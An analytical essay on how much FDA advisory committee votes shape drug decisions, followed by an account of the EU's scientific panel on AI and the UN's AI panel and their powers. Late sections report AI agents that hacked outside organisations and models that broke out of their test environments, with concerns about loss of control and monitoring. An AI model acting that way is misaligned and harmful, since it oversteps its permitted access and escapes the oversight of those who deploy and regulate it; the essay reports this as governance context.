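*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. It compares the majority votes recorded in the minutes with what the FDA then did. By the end of November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision. The rate was almost the same for new drugs, new uses of existing drugs and safety measures such as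 stronger warnings.

For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

| Committee's vote | FDA's position one year later | FDA's position in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers dropped eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

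The last column shows that the FDA eventually approved one in three drugs that received a negative vote, but it approved only eight of the 66 within a year. The median gap between a negative vote and an approval was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. A company can run another trial in that time, so a later approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled the panel.

The FDA had also not yet approved 22 of the 149 drugs that won a committee's backing, so when the two disagreed early on, the agency was more often the stricter one. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found the same tendency in 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. For most of the 22 drugs, however, the FDA was only slower than its advisers, and by late 2022 it had approved all but five of the 149.

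The FDA rarely approves a drug soon after an advisory committee votes against it. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes a separate study that counted six such approvals in six years.

The FDA seldom asks for a second vote. It did so for eight new drugs over the 12 years. Six of them had lost the first vote, but all eight won the second and were approved. Another 20 drugs lost their vote and later gained approval without a second one. New evidence may well have justified many of those approvals, but the panels never voted on it.

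### Fewer drugs to vote on

The FDA kept agreeing with its committees but consulted them much less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55% of the drugs the agency approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6% of those it approved in 2021.

Drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings that voted on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. AJMC, a managed care journal, gives the fall as 50 to eight in its report on a talk by Daval, but this seems to compare all meetings in 2012 with only those that voted on new drugs in 2021.

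The number of meetings without a vote on a decision fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021. This decline has attracted less notice, but it may matter more for the committees' influence. At these meetings, members discussed subjects such as how companies should design their trials. Advice on a trial's design can change the evidence it produces, whereas a committee voting on an application can only judge a trial the company has already run.

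Daval and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Meetings take a lot of work, and the FDA may have become more selective or come to rely more on its own reviewers and on experts from industry. The pandemic probably explains little, because the agency could hold meetings online.

Since 2007, American law has required the FDA either to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approving it or to summarise why it did not in its letter to the company. Most of the new drugs the FDA approves do not go to a committee, so it usually has to give an explanation, but a short one is enough.

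### Convinced, or already decided?

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The FDA may often find its advisers convincing, the advisers may be good at predicting what the FDA already planned to do, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Committee members and FDA reviewers also read the same trial results, so they may often reach the same view independently. All of these would produce similar rates of agreement.

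The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer to its advisory committees and when. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised that dose without consulting the committee again.

A 2026 case shows that a decision can match a vote without the vote having had much effect. Capricor, a small biotechnology company, applied to sell deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that weakens the muscles, including the heart. Two days before its advisory committee met in July, the FDA published briefing documents arguing that the main trial had not met its goals. The committee then voted 9 to 3 that the evidence did not show the therapy worked on the heart. In November the FDA rejected it, accusing the company of "serious data integrity violations", including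 changes to its statistical plan after the fact (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). That plan had already been in dispute at the July meeting. A researcher would count this as a vote the FDA followed, but the FDA had taken much of its position before anyone voted.

The wording of the question mattered too. Capricor (2026) complained that the FDA had asked about a narrower use than the company had proposed, and had not asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The company also said that members broadly supported the results on arm function in a separate discussion without a vote. Capricor has an interest in this reading, but at least one member who voted no, Cynthia Tifft of the National Institutes of Health, was also frustrated with the wording, according to BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy*. Daval and colleagues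 found that the wording of questions about approval varied considerably between meetings, and they consider its effect on votes a subject for further research.

Daval and colleagues compared only votes and decisions. A better test would compare FDA reviewers' views before a meeting, which can often be found in the briefing documents, with the agency's final decision. If officials changed their minds more often after a vote against them than after a vote in their favour, that would be good evidence that the panels influenced them.

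### The Alzheimer's drug

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and a committee is over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The committee voted almost unanimously against it, but the FDA approved it in 2021, and several members resigned.

The committee had voted on whether the trials showed that the drug helped patients. The FDA instead approved aducanumab because it clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency accepted the reduction in amyloid as a surrogate marker, a measurable sign that stands in for a benefit patients would feel. It used its accelerated approval programme, which allows this when the marker is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, on condition that the company then tests whether it does.

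According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*, some of the members who resigned said the FDA had told the committee that it would not rely on amyloid. If they are right, the FDA approved the drug for a reason it had told its advisers to leave aside, so their vote did not address the basis for approval.

Even so, the vote may have had some effect. Ordinary approval would have been easy if the committee had found the trials convincing, and its negative vote may have pushed the agency towards the accelerated route, which requires another trial. The percentages don't capture this kind of influence because they reflect only whether the FDA approved the drug.

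Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, one of the members who resigned, co-authored the studies of votes and of the falling number of meetings, so he is not a neutral judge of how the FDA treats its committees. But the counts come from public minutes and decisions, so anyone can check them.

The dispute also gave the FDA a reason to ask less often, since it cannot be criticised for overruling a vote it didn't request. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency's decisions, interprets Daval and colleagues' work as showing that the FDA avoids going back to its committees to protect its reputation. This may be true, but Daval and colleagues measured what the agency did, not its reasons.

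### The gap of 2025 and 2026

The number of FDA advisory meetings kept falling in 2025, and the meetings stopped after July. BioSpace, citing the investment bank Jefferies, counted seven that year. At the last one, advisers voted 10 to 1 that two companies had not shown that the drug Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA rejected the application in September. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*, the total number of committee meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025.

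Jefferies also found that the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases in 2025 (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's cancer drug Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected SI-6603, Seikagaku's injection for leg pain from a slipped disc, after a positive one.

Seven cases are too few to show a change of policy. The 95% confidence interval for the 2025 figure runs from about 10% to 82%, which includes the old rate of 16%. At that rate, the FDA would go against its advisers at least three times in about one of every 11 years with seven cases. The drop in meetings is much better evidence that something changed, because it doesn't depend on a handful of decisions.

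Two officials gave most of the reasons. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of meetings on specific drugs, "I don't think they're needed". He called them redundant and a tremendous amount of work for both the company and the agency. He later appeared to retreat from these remarks, and resigned in November during an investigation into his conduct. In early 2026 an unnamed senior official complained to reporters that the meetings were costly and slow, that some members asked questions without doing the reading, and that companies carefully selected the members of the public who spoke.

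Tidmarsh could have cited the 88% agreement as evidence that the meetings are unnecessary, but the FDA may reach the right conclusion partly because its reviewers know they will have to defend it in front of specialists. The committees' defenders mostly argue instead that the meetings are useful even when they change nothing. In April 2026 Tristan Manalac of BioSpace collected the views of several consultants and company heads, in a story that is now part of McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. Steven Grossman, who runs a regulatory consultancy, said that people who think the FDA got an approval wrong can often go back to the committee's transcript. Paul Romness, who heads a drug company, said that the meetings give the agency a "social license" for controversial decisions. Both men may be right, though they have a commercial interest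 in knowing how the FDA makes decisions.

Some evidence supports the official's complaint about speakers. HealthDay describes a study by Leah Rand and colleagues of 1,481 statements by members of the public at meetings from 2015 to 2023. Most speakers favoured approval, and nearly half were patients or relatives. But the deramiocel committee heard painful testimony from families and still voted 9 to 3 against the therapy. Waivers for financial conflicts were rare from 2015 to 2024, according to GAO's figures, although the official said that the FDA had granted many.

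The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in 2025, which also weakens the case for advisory meetings, because outsiders can now read why the agency turned a drug down. But a letter comes after the decision, when advice can no longer change it. And when the FDA approves a drug that its advisers doubted, as it did with aducanumab, there is no rejection letter to publish.

Policy was probably not the only cause of the gap, since a regulator can also stop taking advice without deciding to. Kristina Capiak, a consultant, told BioSpace that committees need planning, staff and steady leadership, and are often among the first things to suffer when an agency is under strain. The drug centre had five heads in 16 months, and the committees had already lost most of their support staff.

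It is hard to tell how much the gap harmed the FDA's decisions. The agency kept deciding on drugs, and any mistakes may take years to emerge. The more immediate loss was a place to argue in public. The unnamed official criticised the committees while defending the FDA's demand that uniQure, which is developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, run a trial in which some patients undergo a sham procedure. People in the field disagreed strongly about whether this was reasonable. A committee could have heard both sides, although the FDA might still have insisted on the trial.

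Many of the FDA's 30 or so advisory panels had not met for a few years by March 2026, according to *FDA should do more to protect adcoms from conflicts, GAO says* (Serebrov, 2026).

### Panels that do not vote

While the drug committees were idle, the FDA used its new "expert panels" for some subjects. In July 2025 it held one on whether hormone treatments for the menopause should keep their boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The panellists spoke in turn, and the agency did not ask them to deliberate or answer a specific question. In November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, and Commissioner Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. By February 2026 the agency had approved new labels for six products.

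On paper, the agency took this advice quickly and in full, but critics believe that it chose speakers whose views it already knew. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace that the organisers "didn't want any real difference of opinion". If they are right, agreement between the panel and the FDA is even weaker evidence that the advice changed the decision than agreement with a standing committee, whose members the agency at least appointed before it knew every question they would face.

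Daval and Kesselheim argue that the panels may also be illegal (Craven 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). In 1993 a federal appeals court held that FACA, which sets rules on openness, applies when an agency asks for advice from people "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA's website says that individual panellists may offer recommendations, which fits the exception for advice from individuals. Daval and Kesselheim suspect that the agency chose this wording to avoid FACA, and think a court might look past it.

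The FDA has a fair defence on a literal reading of the 1993 ruling, because nobody asked the panellists for a joint conclusion. Makary's remark weakens that defence, because someone who bases a decision on "the panel" is treating its members as more than unconnected speakers.

Daval and Kesselheim also point out that the law requires the FDA to hold committee meetings on new drugs regularly and at appropriate intervals, so in their view the agency cannot simply stop holding them. A court could enforce this more easily than the rule on groups, since it would only have to count meetings, but the word "appropriate" gives the agency a lot of discretion.

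Genevieve Kanter, who has studied conflicts of interest on the committees, told Craven that people who follow the FDA generally consider the panels unlawful. She doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. She thought a successful suit might only force the agency to check for conflicts and make papers public, and that the agency could still use the panels to justify positions it had already chosen.

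In August 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes plant-based diets, sued over a similar arrangement elsewhere in the health department, asking a court to withdraw the government's dietary guidelines. Nutrition Insight's *Physicians Committee sues US government over food industry influence in dietary guidelines* reports that an official committee of 20 nutrition experts had recommended more plant-based food. The Physicians Committee alleges that the government set this advice aside in favour of a "secret panel" of nine consultants, eight of whom had ties to the food industry or to low-carbohydrate diets. If the consultants did jointly write a basis for the guidelines, the 1993 distinction would help the government less in this case than it helps the FDA.

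### The committees return

The FDA's cancer drug committee met again on 30 April 2026 to consider two AstraZeneca drugs. Members voted 7 to 1 for a new use of Truqap in prostate cancer and 6 to 3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer pill.

In the camizestrant trial, doctors switched patients to the new drug as soon as a blood test found a mutation linked to resistance, instead of waiting for the cancer to grow. The drug cut the risk of disease progression or death by 56%, but there was no proof yet that patients lived longer. Several panel members said such proof would have reassured them. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told McKenzie that the trial was never large enough to provide it. She supported approval but thought a general discussion about switching early would have been more useful than a vote on the application.

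The FDA then asked AstraZeneca for further analyses and postponed its decision, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. In September it granted the drug only accelerated approval (FDA, 2026). BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* treats this as a defeat for the committee, and in a simple count it would be one, but the vote was probably one reason for the extra analyses. The FDA had questioned the trial's design before the meeting, so it might have asked for them regardless.

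A regulator that resumes asking for advice can still get poor advice if the wrong people are on the committee. In July 2026 an FDA committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reports that there was little solid evidence that the peptides were safe or effective, and calls the result a victory for Health Secretary Kennedy's agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

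In late September the FDA (2026) called its committees a "cornerstone" of its work and announced the recruitment drive for new members. This was a marked change from Tidmarsh's remarks a year earlier, and it came after Makary had left in May. But Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the drive, was due to leave on 4 December. BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down* reports that Sara Brenner, who had held the post in early 2025, would replace him. Akin pointed out in November that filling seats does not determine how often the agency will convene the committees. The FDA's attitude to them has changed with its leaders and could change again.

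### Who has to answer

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for aviation or finance, and it would be hard to make one. EASA's Scientific Committee does not vote on products, and the best evidence of its influence is the wording of the agency's AI guidance. The FAA decides which tasks its rulemaking committee takes up, so a high adoption rate for the committee's recommendations would partly reflect what the agency already wanted to do. The Federal Reserve does not publish its Model Validation Council's advice, so outsiders cannot compare it with the Fed's decisions.

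A duty to reply would at least leave a record. Such duties exist, but they are patchy:

| Who must reply | To what | What the reply must contain |
|---|---|---|
| US President | Public recommendations of a presidential committee | A report to Congress within a year on what he or she will do, or why nothing |
| FDA | Advice from a drug committee | Within 90 days, notice to the companies affected of its decision, or of why it has not made one |
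| EMA's main committee for human medicines | Draft opinions of the Committee for Advanced Therapies | Scientific reasons for any departure from the draft |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Recommendations of its Investor Advisory Committee | A prompt public assessment and a statement of any action it plans |
| US Transportation Secretary, for the FAA | Recommendations of the National Transportation Safety Board | A written reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal |

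The FDA's duty mainly protects companies waiting for a decision and does not require the agency to explain itself to the committee. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, has a more useful duty because it must reply publicly to its advisory committee. Congress created this duty in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also makes clear that the SEC need not agree with the committee. The committee represents investors and is not a scientific panel, but the same duty could apply to one.

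The safety board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, is not an advisory panel either. It publishes its recommendations, so anyone can see which ones the government has refused. FACA does not require the FAA to be similarly open about its own rulemaking committee's recommendations, so an engineer on that committee may spend two years on a proposal and never learn why it was not adopted.

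In Europe, authorities that receive a recommendation from the ESRB must act on it or explain why they have not. This rule does not cover the advice that the ESRB gets from its own scientists.

None of this shows that a duty to reply changes decisions. An official can satisfy most of these rules with a few vague sentences. After the FDA approved aducanumab, Kesselheim and his co-authors asked it for clearer public criteria on when it calls a committee, how it words the questions and how it responds to a negative vote. A rule on responding to negative votes would not have stopped the approval, but the committee's members could have asked for a written explanation of why amyloid had become the deciding evidence.

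## Which public panels advise on advanced AI, and what powers do they have?

The EU's scientific panel on AI can send officials a formal warning about a particular company's model without being asked, and the officials then have two weeks to decide how to respond. An FDA committee, by contrast, discusses the matters the agency brings to it. The United Nations also appointed an AI panel in 2026, but it serves all governments and has no regulator to advise.

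### Sixty experts attached to an enforcer

The EU panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". In the AI Act, unlike in finance, this term means a large-scale risk from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

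The European Commission set the panel's rules in March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It opened applications that June, with a deadline of 14 September (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It named the members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), more than eight months after the deadline and two months before the AI Office was due to receive its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

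Members serve for two years, and the regulation sets no limit on renewals. It allows up to 60 members, and the Commission decided to fill every seat. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and research with a proven impact on AI or on the study of its effects. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), they also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

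- testing what models can do and how they tend to behave
- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks
- misuse, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the manipulation of populations
- attacks on computer systems
- how well companies protect their models from theft or leaks
- dangers that come from the models themselves, such as deception or self-replication
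- measuring the computing power that goes into training a model

The Commission wrote this list for the rules on general-purpose models, which were about to take effect. The regulation also mentions expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. Because terms last two years, the Commission can ask for different specialists in the next call without changing the regulation.

### Quotas by passport

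Each EU country, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel and can have no more than three. The Commission can leave a country out if nobody suitable applies, or if including someone would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats.

Nationals of European Economic Area countries make up 49 of the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel on AI, according to the list that the European Commission updated on 5 November 2026. Each of these countries except Liechtenstein has at least one member. Seven, including France, Germany and Italy, have three, the maximum. The other 11 members include two each from Britain, Canada and the United States and one from China.

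A country quota can keep out a better candidate, such as a fourth German specialist who is stronger than the only applicant from a small country. The damage is probably limited, because one seat for each of 30 countries still leaves half the panel open. In return, national authorities can expect someone on the panel to know their country, which may matter when they ask the panel for help.

The quota applies to nationality, not to where people work. Three members are at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two others used to be, according to the University of Cambridge. The five fill places for Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland, although the centre is outside the EU. People who have worked together may share assumptions about which risks matter most, and a nationality quota does not correct for that.

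### Independent of companies, less so of the Commission

Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban covers the time of application and the whole term, but not earlier jobs or contracts, so someone could leave an AI company and apply a few days later.

Every candidate must complete a declaration of interests covering the previous five years of jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and legal work, along with seats on boards and scientific advisory bodies. Candidates also list research support, including money that went to their institution, and current investments above a set amount. They must also mention relevant circumstances of a spouse, child or parent. The Commission rejects applications with incomplete forms and publishes the members' declarations and CVs.

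The regulation does not mention shares, so owning shares in an AI company does not automatically disqualify anyone. The panel's secretariat has to identify and manage any conflicts of interest that result, and the Commission must consider them again when it picks members for a particular task.

The AI Office provides the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to the final version. Members recommend a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission makes the appointments. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Cambridge centre, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

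Under the regulation, the Commission can also dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for applications also allows dismissal of members who can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's discussions. Neither document makes unwelcome advice a ground for dismissal, though "effectively" leaves some room for interpretation. As at EASA, officials could also wait for a critic's term to end.

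The AI Act bars members of its scientific panel from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Act's more detailed independence rules cover ties to companies but not to the Commission. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become Lead Scientific Adviser. He was still on the panel's list in November. If the post is inside the AI Office, as the report implies, one of the panel's members also works for the body it advises.

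### How the work gets done

Small teams do most of the work of the sixty-member panel. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may then appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays all three if the AI Office asked for the task. Other members receive travel expenses and sometimes the cost of their stay.

The panel's tasks include developing tests for models and advising on which models pose systemic risk. National authorities that police AI products can also ask for help, but the AI Office first checks whether a request is necessary and proportionate, and whether the panel has the capacity to serve all countries fairly. It has two weeks to answer and must give reasons if it refuses. The Commission can also hire a member to test a model on its behalf. It must then consider whether that person can still do any current panel work impartially, and if not,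 pass the work to someone else.

Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on an alert, but the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A professor who suspects that a new model is dangerous would therefore have to build her case unpaid. The rule may not stop anyone, since many academics do unpaid public work, but it gives members a reason to put the AI Office's priorities first.

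If at least three members want to hear from companies or others, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. A hearing is the panel's simplest way to question a company, although the regulation does not oblige anyone to attend.

### From suspicion to alert

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out the grounds, and the regulation fills in most of the procedure:

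1. Members must have reason to suspect one of two things. Either a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. They write the alert. Under the third paragraph of *Article 90*, it must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Members can add anything else they find relevant, including information they have gathered themselves.
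3. The panel votes, and at least a simple majority of its members must agree. If that means a majority of all 60, an alert needs 31 votes.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office over a secure connection. It can correct or withdraw the alert later.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, and either begins one of the measures the Act allows or closes the alert.
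6. Before it takes a measure, the AI Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states are represented. It can then demand documents, test the model or ask the company to make changes. The secretariat picks a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measure.

The second ground in step 1 will often be easier to establish than the first. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also decide that a model below this threshold is equivalent, based on its number of parameters, training data size or number of registered users. If a company trained a model above the threshold without telling anyone, members who can estimate computing power might work that out without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

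An alert of this kind could lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company would then have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. An alert about a concrete risk requires more from the panel, because members must describe something specific that a particular model could cause in the EU.

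The AI Office's duties are fairly light. It must evaluate the alert, decide within two weeks whether to look into the problem, and tell the Board before it acts, but it can choose not to act. The office can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. A busy or reluctant office could use such requests to restart the two-week period, although it would have to find something to ask for.

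The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents or a national authority's request for help. A majority of the EU's chosen experts could therefore formally warn of a danger and be told only that the case is closed. The office might well explain its decision anyway, since it needs the panel's goodwill, but members could not require it to.

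The public might not learn of the alert either. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests, but alerts are not listed separately among the items it must publish. There is good reason to keep some alerts confidential, since one that described how to misuse a model could help someone do it. Publishing only that the panel had sent an alert, and that the office had acted on it or closed it, would reveal much less.

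Requiring a majority protects companies from one expert's pet concern. The regulation cites the possible consequences for the company concerned as the reason for the threshold. But the threshold also means that a handful of specialists in, say, biological weapons must persuade 20 or 30 colleagues who know little about the subject. The panel can make this easier in its own rules, which must cover voting, including by "silence procedure". Under this procedure, a proposal generally passes unless enough people object by a deadline.

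### Asking for a company's documents

To support an alert or other advice, members may need information that only the company has. They cannot demand it from the company directly, and their request has to go through the AI Office and then the Commission.

A rapporteur starts a request for information and needs the backing of at least a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members. This threshold is lower than the majority needed for an alert, which makes sense because a request does a company less harm. The request must name the people who want the information and explain the purpose. It must also show that the rapporteur could not complete the task without the information, and that it asks for no more than the task requires.

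The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. As with alerts, the two weeks start only once the request is complete. If the office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the company a formal request. If it refuses, it tells the panel why. It also reports regularly to the Board on the requests it has received and what it decided, so member states can see if it repeatedly refuses the panel's requests.

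According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a formal request to a company must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the company's answer is not good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will keep them confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

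These limits are understandable, because the documents might describe how a company protects its model from theft, and sixty readers are harder to trust than three. But the limits also make the alert harder to use. If a team of three found something alarming in a company's files, an alert would still need a majority vote from a panel whose other members had not seen the evidence. Those members would have to rely on the three, who have signed declarations of confidentiality and might not be free to describe what they read.

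Only a rapporteur can ask for documents, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs. On a plain reading of the regulation, panel members who start work on an alert about a company on their own initiative may therefore have no one entitled to request documents unless the Commission agrees to appoint a rapporteur. The Commission could solve this easily, because the call for applications provides for appointing a rapporteur for an alert.

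### Why companies sit in a separate forum

The independence rules keep AI companies' engineers off the panel, although they know more about their companies' models than anyone on it. The Commission hears from companies through the Advisory Forum, a second body it appointed on the same day. The forum has 174 members, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which attributes the number to the Commission. They come from industry, civil society and universities and also serve two-year terms. Some EU agencies, including those for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, have permanent places, as do the organisations that write technical standards.

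The forum and the scientific panel treat members' interests very differently. In the forum's first big decision, at its second meeting on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. The commercial co-chair, Catarina Santos Nunes, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI-powered analytics platform. The scientific panel's rules would almost certainly bar her because she works for a provider of an AI system. The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, works on fundamental rights at the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.

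Like the members of the FAA's rulemaking committee, the co-chairs openly represent particular interests. That would not work on the panel, because a company employee could be voting on an alert about a competitor's model.

A drawback of the separation is that the EU panel, like an FDA committee without its industry seat, has nobody from a company present when it discusses, for example, how to test a model for dangerous skills. Hearings and contact between the two bodies can partly fill this gap. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the panel's chair and vice-chair attended the forum's November meeting to explain their work and explore what the bodies could do together.

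The forum's remit is wider than the panel's and includes technical standards and the practical problems of applying the Act. In November the AI Office proposed subjects on which it wants advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only the panel can send a qualified alert, so a company on the forum that knew of a danger in a rival's model would have to tell the AI Office directly or persuade the panel to send an alert.

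### The first six months

The AI Office used its new powers before the panel had done much. On 29 August 2026, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some were about safety and security, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data. Mondaq does not mention the panel in connection with either set.

The panel's first visible contribution was a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. At the time, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The meeting covered incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether humans can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that help to improve themselves.

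Members then suggested questions for the AI Office to ask the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment and whether the EU had been affected. It also asked what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices.

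This was quicker and friendlier than the formal route. The AI Office was already writing to the companies, so no rapporteur had to collect 20 signatures. But the office decided which questions to send, and the rules that entitle a rapporteur to read a company's answers were written for requests that the panel initiates. The only account comes from the Commission, which appointed the panel. The Commission does not say whether any member has seen the replies, and it has not published the panel's questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the final request came from the experts.

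No alert or opinion has appeared so far. The Commission's page on the panel listed none in early November, and its account of the 23 November meeting mentions none. That was the panel's second regular meeting and the first in person. Members were still deciding what to study first in five areas: testing models, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

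An alert asks the AI Office to look into something, and the office was already looking into the hacking incidents, so the lack of an alert does not show that the panel was timid. The power to issue alerts will matter more when members see a danger that officials have missed or would prefer not to pursue for political reasons. No such case is publicly known.

The incidents have raised a legal doubt that could weaken the panel's alerts. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports uncertainty over whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model", so the panel could probably send an alert about such a model. But an alert only prompts the AI Office to use powers it already has. If the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, the company could refuse to cooperate.

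### A panel for every government

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much larger audience and no enforcement powers behind it. The idea came from an advisory body set up by the UN Secretary-General. That body spent nearly a year studying the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that governments needed a common scientific basis for these discussions (Minkara, 2026). UN members committed to such a panel in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

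In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, for three-year terms ending on 11 February 2029. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, but serve in a personal capacity. This is a looser standard of independence than the EU's, which considers who pays the candidate. A company employee can apparently sit on the UN panel as long as he or she does not represent anyone else.

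The looser rule is easier to defend here because the UN panel makes no decisions about particular companies. Its mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do. Each year it is to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and present its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that the Assembly created in the same resolution. Governments do not have to adopt the findings or explain why they disagree.

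The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its term began and in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven areas. Some, such as trends in AI science and security, are also on the EU's list, but the UN panel also covers economic effects, health and education, human rights and democracy, and child safety. Its first full report is due in 2027, and it plans to issue shorter thematic briefs as the technology develops.

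According to the United Nations (2026), the panel found that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence before they regulate but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The dilemma is real, but the panel can't tell governments how to resolve it because it is not allowed to prescribe policy.

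The panel's two co-chairs have used stronger language than its mandate does. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on the EU panel, warned that science currently can't guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a statement about the limits of evidence and fits the panel's role. The journalist Maria Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". She may be right, but this is a political judgement about companies and markets, and a government that disliked the report could use it to question the panel's neutrality. Both were speaking for themselves in a press release, so readers should judge the report by its own text.

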